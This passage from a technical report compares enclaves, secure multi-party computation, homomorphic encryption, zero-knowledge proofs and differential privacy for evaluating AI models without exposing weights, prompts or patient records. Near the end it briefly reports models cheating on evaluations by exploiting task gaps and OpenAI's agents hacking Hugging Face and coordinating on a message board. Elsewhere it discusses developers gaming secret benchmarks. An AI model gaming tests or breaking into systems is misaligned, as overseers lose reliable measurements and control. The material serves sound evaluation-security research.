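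| FuseFSS (2026), GPT-Neo | same | 5.1 seconds, 3.9 GB | 85 minutes, 3.9 TB, plus 65.7 TB of keys |
| BumbleBee (2025), LLaMA-7B | two curious parties, no dealer, ordinary processors | 832 seconds, 5.6 GB | 9.6 days, 5.6 TB |

The FuseFSS times exclude preparation, and Ma and colleagues treat the model's weights as public unless stated otherwise, so case A would probably take longer. BumbleBee is closer to case A because it hides both the prompts and the weights and needs no dealer. Nearly ten days is long but not impossible for an important test, and ten pairs of machines could finish in a day because the prompts are independent.

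Written answers take much more time and traffic because the model produces them one token at a time. If each answer had 200 tokens, BumbleBee would need more than five years and 1.1 million gigabytes of traffic. Tests of dangerous capabilities often need longer answers.

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Microsoft Research platform for testing secret models on secret benchmarks, and reports measurements from a setup very close to case A. With SIGMA on two machines with H100 GPUs, joined by a 24-gigabit network, Llama2-7B took 12.3 seconds per test item, about 230 times as long as without protection. An enclave added only about 1% to the unprotected running time. For 1,000 prompts, SIGMA would take 3.4 hours and send 38.6 terabytes, an amount that would take more than three and a half days to send over an ordinary 1-gigabit connection.

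SIGMA's published speed, almost 70 times that of BumbleBee on models of the same size, is a misleading comparison because SIGMA uses GPUs and a dealer. According to Das and colleagues, its published times also leave out the preparation, which produces 255 gigabytes of keys per query for a model of this size. Among all 1,891 possible pairs of systems in their survey, they found only one pair with directly comparable published results. They also found that no reported speed-up came from better cryptography alone. Two institutions planning a test should therefore time a few prompts on their own machines before relying on published figures.

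The larger problem is model size. Leading models have a trillion weights or more. The largest model run with conventional protection had 340 million weights in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, and Das and colleagues found no larger one by July 2026. Some newer systems handle bigger models, but they encrypt only part of the computation or use a model that activates only some of its weights for each token.

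For a model with 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues project 2.3 hours per token with BumbleBee's method and about two minutes with SIGMA's, compared with a few hundredths of a second without protection. A thousand multiple-choice answers would take 96 days with BumbleBee's method. They would take 32 hours with SIGMA's, but the dealer would first have to spend two weeks delivering 1.4 million gigabytes of keys over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second network. These projections extend results from much smaller models, so only their order of magnitude is reliable.

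Secure multi-party computation is already practical for smaller models. Rajore and colleagues tested VGG16, an image classifier, at a third of a second and 0.3 gigabytes per image. If the model in case B were a similar classifier for scans, the hospital and the developer could test it on 1,000 patients in under six minutes. They could do this without an enclave and without revealing the scans or the weights to each other.

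### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In case A, the evaluator would encrypt its prompts and send them to the developer. The developer would run the model on the encrypted prompts and send back encrypted answers, which only the evaluator can read. The weights never leave the developer's machines, and the evaluator can grade the answers however it likes.

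Homomorphic encryption takes far fewer messages than secret sharing but much more calculation. Every encrypted number contains a little random noise, and each multiplication increases it. Before the noise makes the number impossible to decrypt correctly, the computer has to reduce it with a slow step called bootstrapping. Encrypted numbers also take up much more space than ordinary ones, and functions such as softmax have to be approximated by sums and products. BumbleBee therefore uses homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and secret sharing for the rest.

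Das and colleagues report that NEXUS, a 2025 system that uses only homomorphic encryption, takes about 52 seconds per token on four A100 GPUs for a model with 7 to 8 billion weights. That speed requires processing 32 prompts together; a prompt run alone takes about 28 minutes per token. Our 1,000 multiple-choice prompts would take around 15 hours, and 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take four months.

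If the model's weights are public, hiding the prompts is much easier. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a trusted side masks the numbers it sends to an untrusted computer, lets that computer do the multiplications, and then removes the effect of the mask. The trusted side's work takes only 19 to 27 milliseconds per token on a model with 72 billion weights, not counting the time to prepare the masks. This could help an evaluator that rents computers to test a large open-weight model, but not in case A, where the weights are secret.

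### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an evaluation, the developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, much like the hash that an enclave can check. The developer then runs the test and proves that the committed model produced the score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

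*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes such proofs for public benchmarks. The benchmark could also stay secret, with only its hash published, but a score on questions that nobody else has seen is hard to interpret on its own. Such scores are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. The proofs verify the result but do not give the evaluator input privacy, because whoever produces them needs both the weights and the prompts. In case A, the developer would still see the questions.

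The time needed to produce these proofs has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, which it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 GPU processes about 110 tokens per second with FlashProve. FlashProve still uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Another system, VerInf, had needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

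At that speed, proving 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take 2.6 hours, and checking the proofs at 17 seconds each would take another 4.7 hours. Merbaum and colleagues cite a slower FlashProve figure of 58.8 seconds to prove a single token after a 1,024-token prompt, or about 16 hours for 1,000 prompts. The figures probably differ because the faster one measures throughput and the slower one measures the wait for one proof. *Sable* (2026) reports similar speeds per weight for models with 32 billion weights, but its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so they may reveal something about the weights.

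FlashProve could help check whether the public gets the model that the evaluator tested, which enclaves leave open. If a developer used the same commitment for the test and for its public service, a proof attached to a public answer would show whether that answer came from the tested model. Infobae lists this among the uses Anthropic has in mind. But FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, and it proves what a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and makes no random choices would answer. Commercial services usually run their models differently, so a developer would have to offer this version to the public or accept that some genuine answers would fail the check.

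### False inputs and revealing results

Multi-party computation does not check whether the inputs are true. If institution 1 enters 3 failures instead of 12, the protocol correctly computes a total of 40. In case A, a developer could enter the weights of a more cautious model. Protection against cheats does not help, because the imaginary trusted third party would have accepted the false input too. Bluemke and colleagues suggest verifying inputs with signatures and zero-knowledge proofs. For example, the protocol could check that the developer's shares add up to the weights it committed to earlier. That would tie the test to a particular model, but the mathematics cannot show that a hospital counted its errors honestly.

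The protocol also doesn't limit what the agreed result reveals. It would compute a function that outputs all the prompts as securely as one that counts correct answers. Even a total can reveal an institution's count. Institutions 2 and 3 know their own counts, so together they can subtract 30 and 7 from 49 and learn that institution 1 had 12 failures. With only two institutions, each can find the other's count by subtracting its own from the total. The pilot on childhood tumours, which combines figures from only two registries, therefore needs random noise as well as its enclave. Parties to a multi-party computation can add such noise to their shares before they open the result, so that none of them sees the exact total.

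## How differential privacy works and what it costs

Suppose a hospital reports that a model gave 100 patients an average risk score of 0.310. One patient withdraws, and the hospital reports an average of 0.304 for the other 99. The scores added up to 31.0 before and about 30.1 afterwards, so the patient who left had a score of about 0.9. Working out a score this way is called a differencing attack. An enclave or a multi-party computation would not prevent it, because either would deliver the same two averages. Differential privacy prevents it by adding random noise to every answer.

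The hospital can't prevent this by refusing any question that differs from an earlier one by a single person, because an attacker can do the subtraction in steps, using many questions about large groups, none of which looks suspicious.

### Rebuilding a database from its answers

In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) treated a database as one secret bit per person, such as whether each patient smokes. An attacker asks how many people in different groups smoke and receives answers that may be slightly wrong. Dinur and Nissim showed that, with enough sufficiently accurate answers, the attacker can still rebuild most of the database.

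*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the simplest reconstruction attack. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, about half of whom smoke. An attacker can ask how many patients in any group smoke, and each answer is within 50 of the true count. The attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for a list of guesses about who smokes that fits every answer to within 50. At least one such list exists, because the true list fits.

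Any list that fits must be mostly right. Suppose a list marks more than 100 smokers as non-smokers. One of the questions was how many of exactly those people smoke. The true answer is above 100, so the hospital's answer was above 50. The list implies an answer of 0, which is more than 50 away from the hospital's, so the attacker would have rejected the list. The same argument rules out a list that marks more than 100 non-smokers as smokers. The attacker's list is therefore wrong about at most 200 patients and right about at least 80%.

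An attacker can't ask about every possible group, because 1,000 patients form 2^1000 groups. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs far fewer questions, and the number grows only in proportion to the number of patients. The attacker can choose the groups at random, and an ordinary computer can find the list. The attack works only if the errors in the answers are well below the square root of the number of patients, which is about 32 for 1,000 patients.

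The attacker needs details that tell the patients apart, such as their ages and postcodes, but doesn't have to name anyone in a question. Cohen and colleagues report that some of them rebuilt data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to resist such attacks. A larger demonstration by the US Census Bureau in 2018 led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, state as a general law that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy". A data holder therefore has to limit both the accuracy and the number of its answers. Differential privacy provides a way to trade one against the other.

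### The definition

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues published the definition in 2006. Let M be a procedure that computes a partly random answer from a dataset. M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where e is about 2.718. In words, replacing one patient's record with any other record makes no answer more than e^ε times as likely as before. D and D′ can swap places, so no answer becomes less likely by more than that factor either. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

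The table shows what this means for an attacker who knows every record except one patient's and thinks there is a 50% chance the model was wrong about that patient.

| ε | An answer can become at most | The attacker's 50% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 times as likely | 51% |
| 1 | 2.7 times as likely | 73% |
| 5 | 148 times as likely | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 times as likely | 99.995% |

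These limits hold whatever else the attacker knows or later finds out, so the data holder doesn't have to guess which other databases exist. But they give little protection when ε is large. A system with ε = 10 can satisfy the definition and still let an attacker become almost certain. Real attackers may learn much less than the limits allow, but the data holder has to show this in some other way.

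### The noise in case B

The noise that the hospital must add to the error rate for case B's 1,000 patients depends on the rate's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change it. Replacing one record changes the number of errors by at most 1, and the error rate by at most 1/1000, or 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy is 100% minus the error rate, so it has the same sensitivity.

The standard method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, whose curve peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its height at x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where b is the scale of the noise. Replacing one record moves the curve sideways by at most 1/1000, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/(1000b)). The definition allows a factor of e^ε, so the hospital needs b = 1/(1000ε).

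With one query at ε = 1, the Laplace noise has a scale of 0.1 percentage points and a standard deviation √2 times that, or about 0.14 points. A true error rate of 12% might come out as 12.1%. The researcher would hardly notice, because testing on only 1,000 patients already leaves a standard error of about one point.

The noise also stops the attack on the subgroup of 50, where the number of errors fell from 10 to 9 after one patient withdrew. If the hospital adds noise at ε = 1 to each count, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 1.4 errors, and the noise in the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2. The attacker might see a difference of 3 or −1 instead of the true 1, and so cannot tell whether the model was wrong about the patient who left.

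### Why every question costs something

If one record can make each of two answers 2.7 times as likely, it can make the pair 7.4 times as likely. The factors multiply, so the values of ε add up. This rule, called basic composition, also holds when the researcher chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. A data holder can therefore fix a total ε for the dataset, called its privacy budget, and stop answering once researchers have used it up. People have to decide who sets the budget and who may use it.

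Suppose researchers ask the hospital twenty questions under a total budget of ε = 1. Under basic composition, an equal split gives each question ε = 0.05. For an error rate on all 1,000 patients, the noise scale becomes 1/(1000 × 0.05), or 2 percentage points, and the standard deviation is about 2.8 points. A true rate of 12% could easily come out as 9% or 15%.

For the subgroup, one record can change the error rate by up to 1/50. The noise therefore has a scale of 1/(50 × 0.05), or 40 percentage points, and a standard deviation of about 57 points. A true rate of 20% could come out as 77% or −37%, which makes the answer useless.

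| Patients in the group | Queries sharing ε = 1 | Standard deviation in patients | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 28 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 20 | 28 | 57 |

The noise is the same number of patients in both groups, but 28 patients are 2.8% of the group of 1,000 and 56% of the group of 50.

Asking the same question twice also uses up budget, because the average of two noisy answers is more accurate than either. The hospital can avoid this by storing its first answer and repeating it. Calculations on answers the hospital has already released use no budget, since they don't use the records again.

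### Small groups

Differential privacy makes it harder to find out whether a model fails more often for a minority, which is often a goal of AI evaluation. Near, Darais and colleagues warn in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that noise affects small groups more. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, differential privacy hides the contribution of small groups by design, and avoiding the exclusion of minorities is a very hard problem. A hospital that releases only the error rate for all its patients would protect the 50 but also hide the model's failures on them.

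The problem is less severe if the researcher plans her questions. Case B needs only two numbers. If each gets half of a budget of ε = 1, the standard deviation is 0.28 points for all patients and 5.7 points for the subgroup.

She can do better by asking separately for the number of errors among the 50 and among the other 950. Each patient then appears in only one count. If group membership is fixed, replacing a record changes only one count, so both can use the full ε = 1. The standard deviation for the subgroup falls to 2.8 points. Adding the two counts gives the error rate for all 1,000 patients with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

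In this version of case B, a 20% error rate measured on 50 patients has a standard error of 5.7 points without noise and 6.3 points with it. The noise adds little to the uncertainty, most of which comes from having so few patients. The answer for the subgroup was useless earlier only because the privacy budget was split among twenty questions.

Pooling data also reduces the relative effect of the noise. If forty similar hospitals each had 50 such patients and added the noise inside an enclave or a joint protocol, their combined count would cover 2,000 patients, and even at ε = 0.05 the noise would have a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points.

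### Tighter accounting

Basic composition assumes the worst case, in which every answer reveals as much as it can about the same patient. This is very unlikely over many answers, because some will mislead the attacker. Advanced composition takes this into account, so its limit on the total privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries. In return, the data holder accepts a small extra term, δ (delta), which is roughly the probability that the privacy loss exceeds that limit.

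Advanced composition does not help with twenty queries at ε = 0.05 each. With δ at one in a million, the advanced composition formula gives a total ε of about 1.23, more than the 1 from basic composition, which adds the values. It helps when there are many more queries. For a thousand queries at ε = 0.01 each, basic composition gives 10, while the advanced formula gives only about 1.8.

The hospital could also draw the noise from a normal distribution and use an accounting method designed for it. The same twenty queries would then have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points on 1,000 patients, instead of 2.8, but it would still be 48 points for the subgroup. Better accounting makes large datasets and long series of questions more useful, but the answers to twenty questions about 50 people would still be too noisy to use.

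### What counts as one record

The definition protects one record, which is the same as one patient only if each patient has one record. If a patient can have up to five of the 1,000 scans, replacing that patient can change the error rate by 0.5 percentage points. To protect patients, the hospital then needs to add five times as much noise or use only one scan from each. If it keeps the noise calculated for single scans, the protection for a patient with five scans weakens to ε = 5.

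An error rate is easy to protect because each record counts as either 0 or 1. An average length of stay is harder, since one patient who stayed for years could change it a lot. The hospital has to choose a limit, such as 60 days, and count every longer stay as 60 days. This limits the sensitivity but makes the reported average too low.

A published ε means little unless the data holder also explains what it covers. The British and American pilot on childhood tumours uses ε = 1. If that applies to each figure separately, the noise on a count has a standard deviation of 1.4 cases, which is tolerable for a total of several hundred but not for a count of 6. Twenty such figures about the same children would add up to ε = 20, and the definition would then allow one child's record to make an answer up to 485 million times as likely. If ε = 1 covers all the figures together, the protection is much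 stronger but the figures are much noisier.

In March 2025 NIST published the final version of its guidelines for judging claims about differential privacy, such as a software vendor's promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database. NIST said that companies and the Census Bureau already use differential privacy successfully but that standards are lacking.

### What differential privacy does not protect

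Dwork's *The Promise of Differential Privacy* describes the definition as a promise to each person that "you will not be affected, adversely or otherwise" by allowing the use of your data. This is strictly true only at ε = 0, when the answers contain no information about the data. At ε = 1, a patient's participation can make an answer that harms her up to about 2.7 times as likely.

Differential privacy does not protect facts about the whole group. Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. The study harms Mary, but it would have harmed her equally if she had not taken part. In case B, the hospital might publish that the model misses most tumours in patients over 80. Anyone could then infer the model's likely result for a particular 85-year-old, whether or not she was among the 1,000. Adding enough noise to prevent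 this would make the evaluation pointless.

The noise also does not protect the model's weights. The hospital calculates how much noise to add from the effect of one patient's record, but the weights affect every answer. A developer can separately use differential privacy in training, which limits what the finished model reveals about any one training record but does not stop someone who obtains the weights from copying them.

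The hospital also still has the original records, and Near and colleagues point out that differential privacy does not necessarily protect stored data. A thief who copies the database gets the exact records, and a dishonest employee can read them without running a query. Patients have to trust the hospital to keep the records safe and to add the noise correctly.

### Adding noise before anyone collects the data

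When people don't trust the data holder, each person can add the noise before sending anything. The oldest method is randomised response. Suppose 1,000 people each have a secret yes or no answer. At ε = 1, each person's device sends the true answer with 73% probability and the opposite with 27%, so nobody who sees a yes can be sure it is true.

The collector can still estimate how many people have a true yes. If 120 people do, about 88 of them will send yes, and so will about 237 of the other 880. That makes roughly 324. The collector subtracts the 269 it would expect if nobody had a true yes, divides the remainder by 0.46, and gets about 120.

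This protection makes results far less accurate, because the noise from all 1,000 people adds up. The standard deviation of the noise in the result is about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.14 when a trusted data holder adds noise once. For a group of 50, it is about 14 points. If twenty questions share the same budget, it is 63 points even with all 1,000 people.

The method makes little sense in case B, since the hospital already has the records. It would suit a study of whether a chatbot gave its users harmful advice, if the users' devices kept the conversations. The errors shrink as more users take part, and the developer has millions of users. But if the conversations are on the developer's servers, as they usually are, adding noise later on the users' devices doesn't hide anything from the developer.

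### Keeping a test set valid

Besides protecting patients' privacy, differential privacy can also help keep a model's test scores reliable. A team that builds a model normally sets aside some records, the holdout set, and uses them only to check the finished model. The first check is reliable. But if the team changes the model after each check and keeps the changes that raise the score, it gradually fits the model to chance features of those records, and the score rises even if the model isn't getting better.

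Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and used half for training and half as the holdout set. The attributes were unrelated to the labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst picked attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the holdout set.

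Noise helps because such accidents come from individual records. If no answer depends much on any one record, the analyst cannot learn the accidents, and what she does learn should also hold for fresh data. Dwork and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Thresholdout, or the reusable holdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a new classifier is. The algorithm computes the answer on both the training set and the holdout set.
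2. It compares the two answers. In the experiment, the threshold was a difference of 4 percentage points, with some noise added.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, the analyst gets the training answer. She learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees with it.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, she gets the holdout answer plus noise, and the algorithm deducts one from a budget.
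5. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

Most questions leave this budget unchanged, because only those that reveal overfitting reduce it. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier despite the noise.

The mathematical guarantee is much harder to use. To answer 100 questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.4 million holdout records, even if only one question reveals overfitting. Testing 100 models chosen in advance with the same accuracy and confidence would take about 415 records. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they chose less cautious ones for their experiment. The evidence that the method works with a holdout set of realistic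 size is therefore a simulation with artificial data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also lists the limit on the number of overfitted questions as a weakness.

### The Ladder

Competition websites have the same problem. Kaggle, for example, publishes the test items without their labels, and teams submit answers repeatedly to climb a leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a team could cheat without building a classifier. The team submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and then submits the majority answer from those lists for each item. Each list it kept matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

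The Ladder prevents this by giving less feedback. It shows a team its new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. The Ladder adds no noise and isn't differentially private, but it relies on the same principle, that people who learn less about the test set can fit less to it.

Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them for the leaderboard. Kaggle's method, which reported scores to five decimal places, greatly overstated how good the attacker's answers were. On the other 8,000 labels, those answers were no better than chance. The Ladder's score stayed within the range expected from chance, even though Blum and Hardt had adapted the attack to it.

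They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking, with only a few changes of place among the top ten, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Because the teams had overfitted little, this test shows only that the Ladder does no harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it stops cheating comes from the simulated attack.

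In theory, the error of Kaggle's method can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions can double it. The Ladder's error grows far more slowly, with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. This assumes one account per team. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

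### The secret prompts in case A

A single score reveals very little about the 1,000 secret prompts in case A. The number of correct answers lies between 0 and 1,000, so it carries about ten bits of information about the whole set. Adding noise to the scores becomes worth considering when the developer tests many versions of its model and sees every score.

Hiding the prompts does not prevent the attack that Blum and Hardt describe. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are yes-or-no questions. Without reading any of them, the developer could submit 400 versions that each answer by a different fixed but random rule, such as one based on the letters in the prompt. It could then keep the rules that score above 50% and build a final version that follows their majority. This version would score about 64% on the secret prompts and 50% on any others. An evaluator would notice 400 such models, but an honest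 developer who keeps whichever version scores best also fits its model to the secret prompts, only more slowly.

The Ladder would be easy to add to the scoring program. Suppose that the best version so far answered 71.2% of the prompts correctly and that each new version differs from it on about 200 prompts. Blum and Hardt's rule then sets the margin at about 1.4 points. The program would still report 71.2% for a version that scored 71.9%, but it would report 73.0% for one that scored 73.0%.

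The Ladder never reports that a model has become worse, which is a serious drawback in a safety test. If an update lowered the model's score from 71.2% to 60%, the developer would still see 71.2%. The evaluator should therefore keep the exact scores, use the Ladder only for the scores it reports to the developer, and send a separate warning if a version does much worse. Each warning reveals a little more about the prompts, but it would be worse for the developer not to know that its model has become dangerous.

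Thresholdout can report a decline, but it needs a second set of prompts that the developer may see. Some benchmarks, such as AILuminate with its public practice prompts, already have one. Thresholdout also assumes that the holdout items are random draws from a larger population. That assumption is reasonable if somebody divides a large pool of prompts at random, but doubtful for a few hundred questions that experts wrote one by one to cover particular dangers.

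An evaluator can also use differential privacy to protect the prompts. Replacing one prompt changes the score by at most 0.1 points, so the noise is the same as for the patients in case B. This limits what the scores can reveal about any one prompt. But it doesn't protect facts about the whole set, such as that 300 of the prompts concern nerve agents, and these may be what the evaluator most wants to hide. The noise is also added only after the model has answered, so the prompts still need an enclave or secure multi-party computation while the test runs.

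## The four technologies compared and combined

Most evaluations across institutions need more than one of the four technologies, because each leaves something exposed. The table sets them side by side.

| Technology | What it hides | From whom | Whom or what one must trust | What can still leak | Cost | Use in AI evaluation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote execution | the data holder's records | whoever sends the code | the data holder, to run the approved code on the real data, and its code reviewer | exact answers and messages hidden in them; the data holder also sees the code and the model | little computing time, but people must review the code | studies at LinkedIn and Dailymotion; 41 tumour models at 32 hospitals |
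| Secure enclave | weights, prompts and records during the run | the other institutions and the machine's operator | the chip maker, the approved code and whoever guards the machine | the exact result and anything else the approved code sends out | roughly 1–8% in ordinary use, 33–38% when evaluators inspect a model's internals | two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite; medical models through MedPerf |
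| Secure multi-party computation | weights, prompts and records during the run | the other participants | the cryptography, the software, and that too few parties collude; usually also that all follow the protocol | the exact result, the model's architecture and the length of the prompts | about 230 times the running time for a model with 7 billion weights, even with GPUs and a dealer | trials with public models and datasets |
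| Differential privacy | the effect of any one record on the answer | everyone who ever sees the answer | whoever holds the exact data and adds the noise | facts about the whole group, and the model's weights | at a total ε of 1, an error of 0.14 points for one answer about 1,000 patients, or 57 points for each of twenty answers about 50 | answers to researchers at LinkedIn and Dailymotion |

Remote execution, enclaves and multi-party computation are mostly alternatives to one another. They determine where a computation runs and who can watch it, and if they all worked perfectly they would give the same answer. Differential privacy changes the answer, and it protects against people who may have had no part in the test, such as someone who reads a published error rate years later.

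### Secret weights and secret prompts

In case A, remote execution alone exposes either the prompts or the weights, depending on whose machine runs the test. Differential privacy alone hides neither while the test runs. An enclave or a multi-party protocol hides both, but it accepts any weights the developer supplies and releases whatever the agreed program outputs.

An enclave closes most of these gaps if both sides approve the code before attestation and the signed result includes a hash of the weights. Attestation only confirms that the enclave is running a particular program, so if the key servers released their keys before the reviewers found a fault, the faulty program would already have had access to the prompts.

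This order makes late corrections difficult. If the evaluator corrects one character of the scoring rule on the morning of the test, the measurement changes, and both key servers withhold their keys until both sides have approved the new version. The parties can keep details that often change in a separate settings file, but they then have to check that file too, since a setting such as "save all outputs" could undo the protection.

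### A secret model and patient records

If the model in case B is secret, remote execution exposes it to the hospital. An enclave or a multi-party protocol prevents this, but the exact error counts can still reveal that the model was wrong about the patient who withdrew. The hospital therefore also needs noise, added before anyone outside the hospital sees the count. An enclave should add the noise before releasing the result. In a two-party protocol, the hospital can add it to its own share.

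With two hospitals or registries, the joint protocol needs more noise than the enclave. Each registry knows the noise it added and can subtract it from the total, so each must add enough to protect its own patients without the other's noise. At ε = 1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 2 cases, compared with 1.4 for an enclave that adds noise once and keeps it secret.

The noise protects patients only if the program computes what the hospital thinks it does. The hospital chose the amount of noise for a count of errors, which one record can change by at most 1. A malicious function could return 0 if a certain patient has HIV and 1,000 if he does not, and noise of one or two would not hide the difference.

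A short outer program can prevent this without anyone having to understand the model:

1. It gives the researcher's code one patient's record at a time, and restarts the code for each patient so that it remembers nothing about the others.
2. It accepts only a 0 (correct) or a 1 (error) in return. It allows the same time for every record and counts a crash as an error, so that delays and crashes cannot carry messages.
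3. It adds up the answers, adds the noise and releases the total.

Whatever the researcher's code does with a record, that record can now change the total by at most 1, and the noise is designed to hide a change of that size. The reviewers need to read only the outer program closely, which is a big improvement on reviewing a model whose weights nobody can interpret. However, this method protects only individuals. Dishonest code could still return a 1 for every patient with HIV, and the hospital would release the approximate number of such patients, labeled as an error rate.

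Google has built similar systems for AI features that run on people's phones. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025), a third-party summary of a Google Research post, a language model inside an enclave grades the phone model's outputs, and only differentially private totals leave the enclave, so the developer can test on real user data instead of invented examples. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) presents a system that combines enclaves with a cryptographic protocol for adding up users' data. If the cryptography hides each user's contribution separately, someone who breaks into the enclave does not automatically get them all.

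The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy‑enhancing technologies* concludes that combinations can make up for the limits of single technologies but are "not silver bullets", because usefulness, efficiency and ease of use remain hard to balance. A combination also requires people to trust each of its parts. Even if an enclave adds noise perfectly, the noise does not protect a patient whose record someone has read from the enclave's memory.

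### Counting what a result can carry

Differential privacy does not protect model weights or whole test sets, so they need a different limit on what a result can reveal. A simple way to set one is to restrict the number of values the result can take. A result with only N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits of information, whatever program produced it.

An accuracy score over 1,000 prompts can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most about 10 bits. The full list of passes and failures carries up to 1,000 bits. Transcripts carry far more, since 1,000 answers of 500 words take up about 3 megabytes, or 24 million bits.

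The next table applies this to a model with 30 billion two-byte weights, or 480 billion bits. It assumes the worst case, in which hidden code uses the whole output to leak weights.

| Output of one test | Most it can carry | Tests needed to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| one accuracy score | 10 bits | 48 billion |
| list of passes and failures | 1,000 bits | 480 million |
| full transcripts | 24 million bits | 20,000 |

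A thief who accepted a rougher copy with four bits per weight would need a quarter as many tests, still far too many for theft through scores to be practical. The same reasoning applies to stealing a test set's answers. If the 1,000 prompts are yes-or-no questions, the answer key contains up to 1,000 bits, so a developer that knows nothing about it needs at least 101 exact scores to work it out completely, whatever its strategy.

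The bound covers only the outputs that somebody has counted. A score with eleven decimals can carry about 37 bits instead of 10, and log files, error messages and running times can carry more. The number of bits also doesn't measure importance, since a single bit can reveal whether a patient has HIV. Counting bits therefore suits large secrets such as model weights, while differential privacy suits small ones such as a single diagnosis.

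### Why a score is not enough

A score of 71.2% shows that the model failed 288 of the 1,000 prompts, but not why. It may have lacked the knowledge, refused to answer, or run out of space, or the answer key may have been wrong. Passes can also be misleading. NIST warns that models sometimes cheat by exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. These passes count toward the score like any other, and somebody usually has to read the transcript to notice them.

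Some of the richer analysis can stay inside the enclave. Bucknall and colleagues want evaluators to see the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, partly because some standard measures need them. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. The enclave could compute this score and release only that number. It could also report results by topic. If the prompts fall into ten topics of 100 each, the ten scores together carry at most 67 bits and show where the failures are.

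But the evaluator has to know beforehand what to compute, and diagnosis usually starts with someone reading the material and noticing something odd. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) gives an extreme example. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, an analysis they could hardly have specified in advance.

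Giving one side more detail reduces the other side's secrecy. A developer that wants to fix a failure needs to see an example, and every example reveals a prompt. In the Gemini evaluation, AVERI read all the responses, and MINT Research reports that Google received a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. An evaluator could also give the developer ten failed prompts after each test and then replace them, which for a 1,000-prompt set means replacing 1% of the prompts.

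Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to examine versions of a model from partway through its training. According to MINT Research, this would require large amounts of the model's raw chains of thought, the reasoning text produced before an answer. Apollo proposes to protect the developer by keeping the work on machines the developer controls and limiting how fast data can leave them.

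Such a speed limit works well for weights because they are large. At 10,000 bits per second, the 3 megabytes of transcripts would take 40 minutes to leave, while the 480 billion bits of weights would take about a year and a half. The limit does little to protect secrets that fit on a page, such as a system prompt or a training trick. None of this stops a competitor from learning from the chains of thought.

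### Evaluations that fit poorly

The technologies work best when an evaluation has a fixed set of questions, a program that both sides can approve and a short result, but much of AI evaluation now doesn't fit this description.

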